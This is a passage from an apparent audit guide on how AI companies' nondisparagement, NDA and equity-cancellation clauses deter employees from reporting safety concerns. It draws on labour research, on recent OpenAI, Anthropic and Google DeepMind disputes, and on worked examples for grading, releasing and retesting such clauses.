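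The researchers and OpenAI contradict each other on whether the company's policies were clear. To settle this, the auditor would need every dated version of the policy, any separate instructions for working with METR, and the messages in which Balesni's managers reportedly approved his work. The researchers' letter urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI responded that it agreed with their recommendations. That response favours the researchers because it seems inconsistent with OpenAI's claim that the policies were already clear, although OpenAI may have been agreeing only with the letter's general aims.

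The public timeline fits both accounts. METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, which could support a suspicion of retaliation. But the leak investigation reportedly began after The Information published an article on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which OpenAI can cite as the reason for it. The researchers deny leaking that information. OpenAI had another reason to tighten security, because police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The first list of suspects would be more informative than any of these dates, especially if it showed why investigators narrowed it to three people.

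The public evidence is too thin to decide between the accounts. It better supports the narrower criticism that OpenAI left its remaining staff unsure which contacts with outsiders could get them fired. This could deter people even if every dismissal was justified. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. That fear has not come true, since the company named METR one of its four outside assessors in November. But employees may still avoid speaking to the assessors informally.

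To measure whether a dismissal deters other employees from raising safety concerns, an auditor can count how many employees contacted evaluators in the three months before it and the three months after it. The auditor can also ask staff in an anonymous survey which contacts they think the policy allows. A company can reduce uncertainty about the policy without revealing private details by giving each dismissed person a dated written reason and a chance to respond, and by telling everyone else which rule the conduct broke.

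The auditor should also read the company's procedure for inspecting personal phones. An engineer who expects an inspection may never message a regulator, a lawyer or a journalist. The procedure should limit any search to material about the suspected leak, exclude messages to government bodies and lawyers, and require someone outside the company to do the search.

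## Judging how serious a clause is

An audit of the invented developer could easily produce dozens of findings, from a threat against someone's shares to a missing paragraph, and the company can't fix them all at once. To decide which matter most, the auditor needs some idea of how much these clauses change what employees do. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside the AI industry, and some of it concerns a different kind of clause.

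### Noncompetes in states that don't enforce them

A noncompete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor after leaving a job. Some US states, including California, refuse to enforce these clauses, but employers there still use them, so researchers can separate the effect of a contract's wording from the effect of the law.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) analysed a survey of about 11,500 American workers. People with a noncompete changed jobs less often, and were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not their state enforced the clause. An earlier version, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), reports that the clause was a factor in about 40% of refusals of competitors' offers, and that people whose employer had reminded them of it were 39 percentage points more likely to turn an offer down. The researchers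 call their results descriptive, and employers may send reminders mainly to people they especially want to keep, so the survey can't prove that the reminders caused the refusals.

Many of these workers seem to have misunderstood the law. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are enforceable. In states that don't enforce them, about 70% of employees made this mistake, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Those who made it put less effort into looking for jobs at competitors, who might have corrected them. Among employees with an offer from a competitor, 71% of those with an unenforceable clause got a reminder of it from their employer, compared with about a third of similar employees elsewhere. According to the review, telling people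 the law may make them more willing to look for another job, but other fears can remain.

An experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters and randomly chose which offers included a noncompete. Removing the clause increased moves between the competing firms by 36% to 52%, which means the clause prevented roughly a quarter to a third of the moves that people would otherwise have made. Starr told The Capitol Forum that unenforceable noncompetes had exactly the same effect as enforceable ones.

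AI researchers differ from these recruiters in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. They can afford a lawyer, but they usually have far more money at stake. Reporting a danger brings no pay rise, so less fear might be enough to prevent it. However, someone who expects many deaths has a much stronger reason to act than someone who wants a new job. A former employer can also discover a new job more easily than a confidential report to a regulator. Education doesn't seem to protect people, since about 41% of signers with more than a bachelor's degree said a noncompete had influenced at least one career move, compared with about 30% of all signers. An auditor can reasonably assume that an unenforceable clause deters some AI researchers, but not that the percentages are the same for them.

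### Employer reviews after states narrowed NDAs

Research on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) is more relevant because it measures what people say. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) describes a study by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr of millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers. After laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped companies from using NDAs to conceal illegal conduct at work, the average employer's rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more about their employers' drawbacks but no more about the advantages. They also became less likely to hide details about themselves, presumably because they were less afraid of retaliation.

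Sockin, Sojourner and Starr explain in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, an earlier version of the study, that the laws that narrowed NDAs also strengthened protection against retaliation, so some of the increase may have come from that.

deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, connect such laws to physical safety. They studied 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020, comparing a company's sites in those states with the same company's sites elsewhere. Workplace safety improved at the sites covered by the new laws. The paper is an early draft, and it doesn't measure whether more employees spoke up, but the result would be surprising if NDAs had silenced nobody.

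Reporting a dangerous model is harder for an AI researcher than describing harassment in a Glassdoor review, which can be done without revealing a trade secret. The researcher's report may depend on confidential test results. Only a few people may know those results, so the company could quickly work out who reported them. Removing one clause might therefore change less at an AI developer than it did on Glassdoor, unless the company also deals with the fear of retaliation.

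### What happens when retaliation costs more

American employers can generally dismiss someone for any reason. From the 1970s, courts in many states made an exception for employees who had claimed compensation for an injury or reported wrongdoing, and let them sue for punitive damages. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared injury rates in states that adopted the exception at different times. Workplace injuries and illnesses fell by 11% to 13% after a state adopted it. Laws passed by state legislatures had a weaker and less consistent effect, and worked better where the penalties were large, which is a reason to doubt that SB 53's $10,000 penalty will do much by itself.

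The study measured injuries, so it can't show how many more people reported hazards. Employers may have become more careful mainly because they expected more compensation claims.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) did measure complaints, but they studied a lower cost to the employee instead of a higher cost to the employer. When states substantially increased unemployment benefits, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations, which suggests that many of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely.

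Unemployment benefits would make little difference to a researcher with $2 million in equity. But people are still more likely to speak up when they expect to lose less by it, so a firm promise not to touch vested equity would probably do far more to encourage this researcher than better unemployment benefits would.

### Surveys of AI staff

In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) quote an anonymous survey of people working at AI companies. One respondent knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and thought using one "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed with the company". Another thought anonymously telling journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

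These answers show that at least one AI employee held the kind of belief that Prescott and Starr found among other workers. They can't show how common such beliefs are, because the paper gives no percentages and its publishers were campaigning for a whistleblower law. The answers also suggest that a clause that appears to forbid reports to regulators might lead some people to go to the press instead, which the company probably wants even less.

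An auditor can get better numbers from a small experiment. Suppose the hypothetical developer surveys 600 staff and gives a randomly chosen half of them a short, accurate statement of what their contracts allow. If 60% of that half say they would report a dangerous model to the state, compared with 45% of the others, misunderstanding of the contracts is probably deterring some staff from reporting. People don't always do what they say they would, so the difference matters more than either percentage.

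### Whether unenforceable clauses are harmless

The noncompete research suggests that a clause can do harm even if the company never enforces it and a court would strike it down, because noncompetes changed behaviour where courts would not enforce them. A company may still argue that such a clause hurts nobody, and Google's statement that it does not plan to enforce DeepMind's nondisparagement clause after people leave comes close to this. But a company that really thinks a clause has no effect loses nothing by deleting it.

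About two-thirds of people who had ever signed a noncompete said it had never affected a career move. In the experiment, many of the freelancers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job had ended. A forgotten clause probably deters few people, but the company can remind them of it with one email, so reminders and threats should count heavily in a grade.

### Whether critics prove that a clause failed

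A clause can deter employees even if some people still speak out. Kokotajlo spoke out, but he had refused OpenAI's exit agreement. Six of the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter stayed anonymous, and their caution is at least as informative as their decision to sign.

Outsiders can count the people who speak, but not those who would have spoken without the clause. Suppose that twelve employees would speak about a serious problem if their contracts clearly allowed it, but only four speak under a restrictive clause. An observer who sees those four may conclude that the clause doesn't work, although it has silenced eight people. Similarly, people wrote about harassment on Glassdoor before the three states changed their laws, but did so more often afterwards.

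Critics are still useful evidence if the auditor knows how the company treated them. If several employees openly reported concerns to a regulator and kept their jobs and equity, their colleagues have reason to be less afraid. deHaan and colleagues note that employees can share information privately or post it anonymously, so even a strict clause rarely stops all information from getting out.

### Four questions for each finding

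For each finding, the auditor records which disclosures the term blocks, how many people signed it, how much money they could lose, and whether the company has used the term or threatened to. The auditor then uses this information to grade the finding under the following rules.

| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Critical | The company has used the term, or threatened someone with it, in a way that could stop a safety disclosure |
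| Serious | There is no known threat, but the term blocks reports to the board or a government body, puts earned pay or equity at risk over a safety disclosure, or restricts such disclosures and features in the company's routine reminders |
| Moderate | The term restricts only evaluators or the public, goes further than the company's secrets require, and carries no special financial penalty or reminders |
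| Minor | The term blocks no safety disclosure and threatens nobody who makes one |

The auditor uses the number of people who signed a clause to rank findings within a grade and to estimate how much work they will take to fix. The number doesn't affect the grade itself, because one researcher who knows about a dangerous model may matter more than 1,000 colleagues who don't. The auditor counts safety staff separately.

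The auditor doesn't lower a clause's grade for being unenforceable, since the research gives little reason to think employees would know that it is. They also write "no known threat" instead of "no threat", because a manager may have made a threat in a meeting.

### Three findings at the invented developer

| Invented finding | Disclosures blocked | Signers | Money exposed | Used or threatened | Grade |
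|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old confidentiality template with no carve-out | Any to outsiders, including regulators | 1,400, including 90 safety staff | Damages if the company sues | Exit emails remind leavers of it | Serious |
| Equity threat to six safety staff | Public criticism | 6 | $12 million in vested equity | The company emailed a warning to all six | Critical |
| Equity award agreement without the trade-secret immunity notice | None | 2,500 | None | No | Minor |

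The old template is still a serious finding, even though the developer stopped using it in 2023 and has never sued anyone under it. It is serious because 90 people who have worked on safety could read it and conclude that they may not contact a regulator. The exit emails make this worse by reminding them of the agreement just as they leave. If an interview revealed that a manager had quoted the template to someone who wanted to contact the Attorney General, the grade would rise to critical.

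The second finding concerns the six safety researchers whose side letters ban criticism for life. In this example, each holds $2 million in vested equity, and the company has warned them by email that they would lose it if they broke their promise, so they don't have to guess whether it would go after the equity. The letters affect only six people, but those six know more than most people about the company's models. The letters still allow reports to government bodies, though the threat may make the researchers wary of making them.

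The award agreement's confidentiality paragraph has a complete carve-out and lacks only the notice that federal trade secret law requires. Its absence does not limit what employees can report, so the company should add the notice but can deal with the other two findings first.

A different missing notice could be much more serious. If the company had never told covered employees about their rights under SB 53, the auditor would ask a sample of them whether they thought they could report a catastrophic risk to the state. If most thought they couldn't, the auditor would grade the omission serious because it would be deterring reports to a government body.

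### Why multiplying scores misleads

Many risk registers score each question from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. The table does this for the three findings, then does it again with the same judgements scored from 0 to 4.

| Invented finding | Disclosures | Signers | Money | Use | Product, scored 1 to 5 | Product, scored 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old template | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 80 | 12 |
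| Equity threat | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Missing notice | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

On the first scale, the equity threat looks half as bad as the old template, mainly because it affects so few people. On the second, it looks as harmless as the missing notice, though only the numbers on the scale have changed. The scores rank the answers without measuring how far apart they are, so a 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2, and multiplying scores gives a number with no clear meaning.

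Multiplying the scores also means the total can fall even if the developer leaves the most important agreements uncorrected. If the developer corrected the old template for several hundred recruiters and sales staff, the score for signers would fall from 4 to 3 and the total from 80 to 60, even though all 90 safety staff would still have the defective agreement.

Multiplying does make sense for real quantities, as in the expected cost of losing equity. An auditor could estimate how many reports each clause prevents. Suppose 1% of the old template's 1,400 signers learn of something worth reporting, and the template deters a quarter of them from reporting it. It would then prevent 3.5 reports. If half of the six researchers know of something and the threat deters 60% of those, it prevents 1.8. On these guesses the old template does more harm, but if only 0.5% of its signers learn of a danger,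 the two do about equal harm. An auditor can't get these percentages for an AI developer from any of the studies.

The auditor should therefore print the four answers next to each grade. A director who thinks 1,400 people without a carve-out matter more than six threatened researchers can then argue for a different order, which a score of 80 or 40 would not allow. In this case the company can start on both at once by withdrawing the threat in six emails while its lawyers draft an amendment for the 1,400.

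## Verifying that deterrent clauses have been repaired

A company that tells an auditor it has fixed a clause may have done anything from answering a journalist's question to rewriting every contract. The table lists four repairs, from weakest to strongest.

| Repair | What the employee gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public assurance | A statement by an executive or spokesperson | The statement may be vague, and later managers may ignore it |
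| Promise not to enforce | A commitment that the company will not use the clause | The clause stays in the contract, and the employee may have to persuade a court that the promise binds the company |
| Signed release | A document in which the company frees a named person from the clause | The company may hold the same power under another document |
| Amendment of every document that held the power | Contracts, equity plans and policies that no longer contain it | Someone may start using an old version again |

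Changing the template for new hires is not the strongest repair, because everyone who signed the old version still has that contract. A promise not to enforce it may change little, since noncompetes deterred people from changing jobs even where courts would not enforce them.

### OpenAI's emails to former staff

On 23 May 2024, six days after Vox's first report, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. Bloomberg reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of them from their nondisparagement agreements. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

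The emails varied. Several recipients quoted theirs in comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post about which former employees might still be unable to speak. One email said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while another released the recipient only from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". The release is the firmer commitment because an intention can change, but the statement of intention covered the whole agreement, apparently including the duty to keep the agreement secret.

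OpenAI told Beth Barnes of METR by email that it would release her from both provisions in the General Release, and that it did not intend to enforce similar terms in other documents she had signed. She considered the email's legal status unclear, because the release can be changed only in writing signed by both parties.

The email released a former employee who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 from the ban on criticism, but not from the duty to hide that the ban had existed, so this person couldn't safely announce the release. They asked human resources for permission to disclose the old agreement and got it, but others may not have thought to ask.

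This secrecy made it hard for outsiders to tell how many people OpenAI had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few former employees had publicly confirmed their release. Kelsey Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had widely retracted the contract. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the releases, and all of them later told her they had been released. Many others confirmed the same. People who signed before 2019 did not always receive an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

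Piper is probably right, because breaking such a public promise would have been hard to hide and would have gained OpenAI little. But the answers from her half-dozen contacts are weak evidence by themselves. Even if the contacts had been a random sample of six, we could only be 95% confident that no more than about 39% of signers were still bound. An auditor with OpenAI's list of signers could have settled the question in a few weeks.

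The exception for mutual agreements is a bigger gap than it looks, because senior people are the most likely to negotiate a mutual promise and often know the most. Piper believed that it covered OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. OpenAI could have released these people from their promises and still kept its own. A company that doesn't want to do that can at least let each person choose between keeping both promises and ending both.

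### OpenAI's equity documents

In the May email, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, but a promise does not remove the cancellation power from the Aestas agreement. In August 2024 Altman said the company had removed the cancellation provisions. To verify this, an auditor would need the amended agreement, the date it took effect and proof that it applied to units granted earlier.

Even that amendment might not have changed OpenAI's control over who could sell. Shortly after the first Vox report, *OpenAI Exodus* had listed four requirements for a full repair. OpenAI would have to retroactively replace the old release of claims with a standard one, release everyone unconditionally from nondisparagement, and let people acknowledge any nondisclosure agreement. It would also have to give them a written, unconditional right to sell in every future tender offer.

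The last demand now looks justified. OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that former employees could take part equally in tender offers, but it ranked them behind current employees in the December sale. An auditor who had closed the finding in June based on that statement would have had to reopen it in December.

### Anthropic's statement

In mid-2024, a commenter on the forum LessWrong alleged, citing private information, that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. In July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

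McCandlish added that Anthropic had been removing these terms from its standard agreements since June. People who had signed them were free to say so, and the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

This was a better starting position than OpenAI's, because nobody's vested equity was at stake. But for people who had already signed, the statement was only a promise not to enforce the clause, and it covered only safety concerns. A former employee who wanted to criticise a military contract would have had to guess whether Anthropic considered that a safety concern. A signed release from the whole clause would have made guessing unnecessary.

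### The dispute at Google DeepMind

*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported on 21 October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, had resigned over the company's military work. Liguori then criticised Google publicly, although her contract forbade it for life. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) quotes her distinguishing between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries".

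Her British colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. On 3 November The Washington Post reported on the dispute after reading one contract and interviewing two current employees. The employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The promise in the contract had no expiry date. Dozens of employees discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

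Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) summarises two replies from Google about its ban on employees criticising the company. An executive told staff that Google does not apply the ban to former employees. A spokesperson said Google had recently changed its new contracts to remove the section that extended the ban beyond employment. New hires therefore still seem to be barred from criticising Google while they work there.

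Staff want Google to change the existing contracts too. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) supports them on this point, because an assurance that Google won't use a clause doesn't remove it from the contract. The assurance protects former employees, but Google gave it to current ones, so someone who left in 2023 would have had to learn about it from the news.

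British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, including those people make after leaving a job. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term so far as it would prevent such a disclosure. But as Radar Digital notes, not all public criticism qualifies. For example, an engineer who thinks Google's published safety policy is too weak might not be reporting any wrongdoing that the law recognises, and would then have to rely on what the contract allows.

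Google could fairly reply that its critics are sometimes wrong. Spider's Web points out that an employee may misjudge a risk or not know the whole context. This is a good reason for Google to answer its critics, but it doesn't justify a lifelong ban.

The dispute may soon be resolved. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that the company was "looking to retroactively amend" the lifelong clauses, while its 1,200 London employees prepared to vote on forming a union. The newsletter is the only source for this, and it quotes no statement from Google. If Google amends the contracts, an auditor should check that the change covers people who have already left and that Google doesn't ask for a new promise in return. The auditor would also need to know how many people the clauses bind, which Google has not disclosed.

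### Writing the release and the notice

If a company only removes a clause from its templates, former employees who signed it won't learn of the change. The SEC's settlements offer a model for notifying people who signed. Its 2015 order required KBR to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed the company's form since the whistleblower rule took effect. KBR had to send them a copy of the order and a statement that they did not need its permission to contact a government agency.

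A notice should arrive together with the release. The following wording is an example for the invented developer, and a lawyer should check it before use:

> The Company releases you from every promise not to criticise it that you made in any agreement with the Company or its affiliates. It also releases you from any term that would stop you from reporting a danger. The Company will keep any similar promise it made to you. You may tell anyone about the old terms and about this release. The Company will not cancel, buy back or restrict the sale of your equity because of what you say. You must still protect trade secrets, security weaknesses, dangerous instructions and personal data. This release takes effect when the Company signs it, and the Company cannot withdraw it. Please sign this release, keep a copy and return one to the Company.

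The last two sentences address the problem Barnes noticed. If the old agreement requires both signatures for any change, a countersigned copy removes the doubt. People who never reply still have a document the company has signed, which is much better than an email describing its intentions.

The auditor compares the release with each document that gave the company the power being released. For the six safety researchers threatened by the hypothetical developer, those documents are the side letter, the equity plan, the award agreement and the tender offer rules. A release from the side letter alone would leave the company free to exclude them from the next sale. The auditor should also ask for the email withdrawing the threat, because the researchers received a specific warning and a general notice may not reassure them.

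### Checking that people know

Suppose the invented developer sends the release to 700 former employees: the 673 who signed a separation agreement and the 27 for whom it has no record. Any of the 27 may have signed one, so the developer treats them all as bound. Doing so has almost no downside, while leaving one out could keep that person silent.

After two months, 630 people have signed and returned their copies. The auditor matches these to the list of 700 by personal code, because a simple count could include duplicate replies. Of the 70 who have not replied, some may have read the release and ignored it, and others may have changed their email address.

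The auditor picks 20 of the 70 at random and calls them. As in the interviews with leavers, the first question is open: "Has the company told you about any change to your exit agreement?" Twelve have heard about the release and eight have not.

- Share of those called who had not heard: 8 ÷ 20 = 40%
- Estimate for all 70: 40% × 70 = 28 people
- Range at 95% confidence: 16 to 42 people

The range is wide because the auditor called only 20 people, and it is valid only if all of them answered. The auditor should count anyone who can't be reached as uninformed, since there is no evidence that they received the notice.

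The calls inform eight people, so about 20 of the estimated 28 would still not know. With a group this small, it makes sense to call the other 50, starting with safety staff, and replace the estimate with a count. The auditor also looks at who the 70 are. If the company has no record for 15 of them, it probably lacks their current addresses and should try another way of reaching them, such as through the equity administrator.

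A signed copy shows that someone received the release but not that they understood it. The auditor can call 60 of the 630 people and ask whether they may now criticise the company's published safety policy or report a danger to the California Attorney General. If six of the 60 wrongly think they can't, that suggests about 63 of the 630 believe this, with a plausible range of roughly 25 to 125. More people might then be staying silent because they misunderstood the notice than because they never got it. In that case, the company should rewrite the notice in plainer words and send it again.

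For people with confidential settlements, whom the auditor contacts only through their lawyers, the release should state expressly that it covers the settlement.

### Keeping the old wording from coming back

Staff can keep using old copies of an agreement after a clause has been deleted. In the spring of 2024, some people leaving Foot Locker still signed the old waiver after the company had begun to remove it. The two Bloomberg articles on OpenAI's announcement of 23 May 2024 differ on whether the company had already removed the nondisparagement wording from its exit papers. *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that it had, while the other article reports that it would. An auditor would settle this by reading the first exit agreements that OpenAI sent after that date.

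| Route | How the old wording returns | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A lawyer or personnel officer reuses a saved copy | Compare every new agreement in the e-signature log with the approved versions |
| Acquisition | The company takes over another firm's contracts and equity plan | Read them before the purchase closes, and send releases to the new staff within a fixed time, such as 60 days |
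| Foreign office | Local lawyers use their own form or an old translation | Get the last ten agreements that each office sent, in the original language |
| Negotiated exit or settlement | An outside law firm adds its usual terms | Have the firm use the company's approved wording, and read every agreement it sends |
| New policy or equity plan | A different document restores the same power under another name | Test each new version on the six disclosures before the company adopts it |

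The fictional developer has had trouble with agreements from its London subsidiary, an outside law firm and a start-up it bought. A new template approved at headquarters would not have fixed any of them. Real companies have the same problem. McCandlish's statement mentioned contracts outside the United States, and the clause at Google DeepMind came to light in London.

Searching for the deleted sentence is useful but can miss a reworded version. For example, someone may replace "disparage" with "make statements harmful to the Company's interests", which restricts the same speech. The auditor should also ask a language model whether any sentence in each new agreement restricts criticism of the company.

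One lawyer or manager should approve all templates, and the e-signature system can block any form that this person has not approved. Someone could still email a contract as an attachment, so the auditor again compares the payroll list of leavers with the log.

### Setting the date for a retest

The audit report should name the date of the next test, because a company under pressure can easily postpone one that has no date. Suppose a developer finishes sending notices that release people from the old clauses on 1 March 2027. The auditor could check on 1 June whether people have received and understood the notices, and return on 1 March 2028 to see whether the old wording has reappeared.

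At the developer's usual rate, about 180 more people will have left by then. Software can compare all their agreements with the approved versions, and the auditor can read the complete files of 50 of them, chosen at random. If nine of the 180 files (5%) are defective, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor reads the files of all departing safety staff in addition to the 50.

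An acquisition, a stock-market listing, a large round of layoffs or a new equity plan should bring the retest forward. So should a public dispute with a former employee, because it shows how the company behaves when a release works against its interests.

The auditor should also compare critics with other holders again at the first tender offer after the repair. If the company has left out someone who criticised it after receiving a release, and the written rules don't explain why, the auditor reopens the finding.
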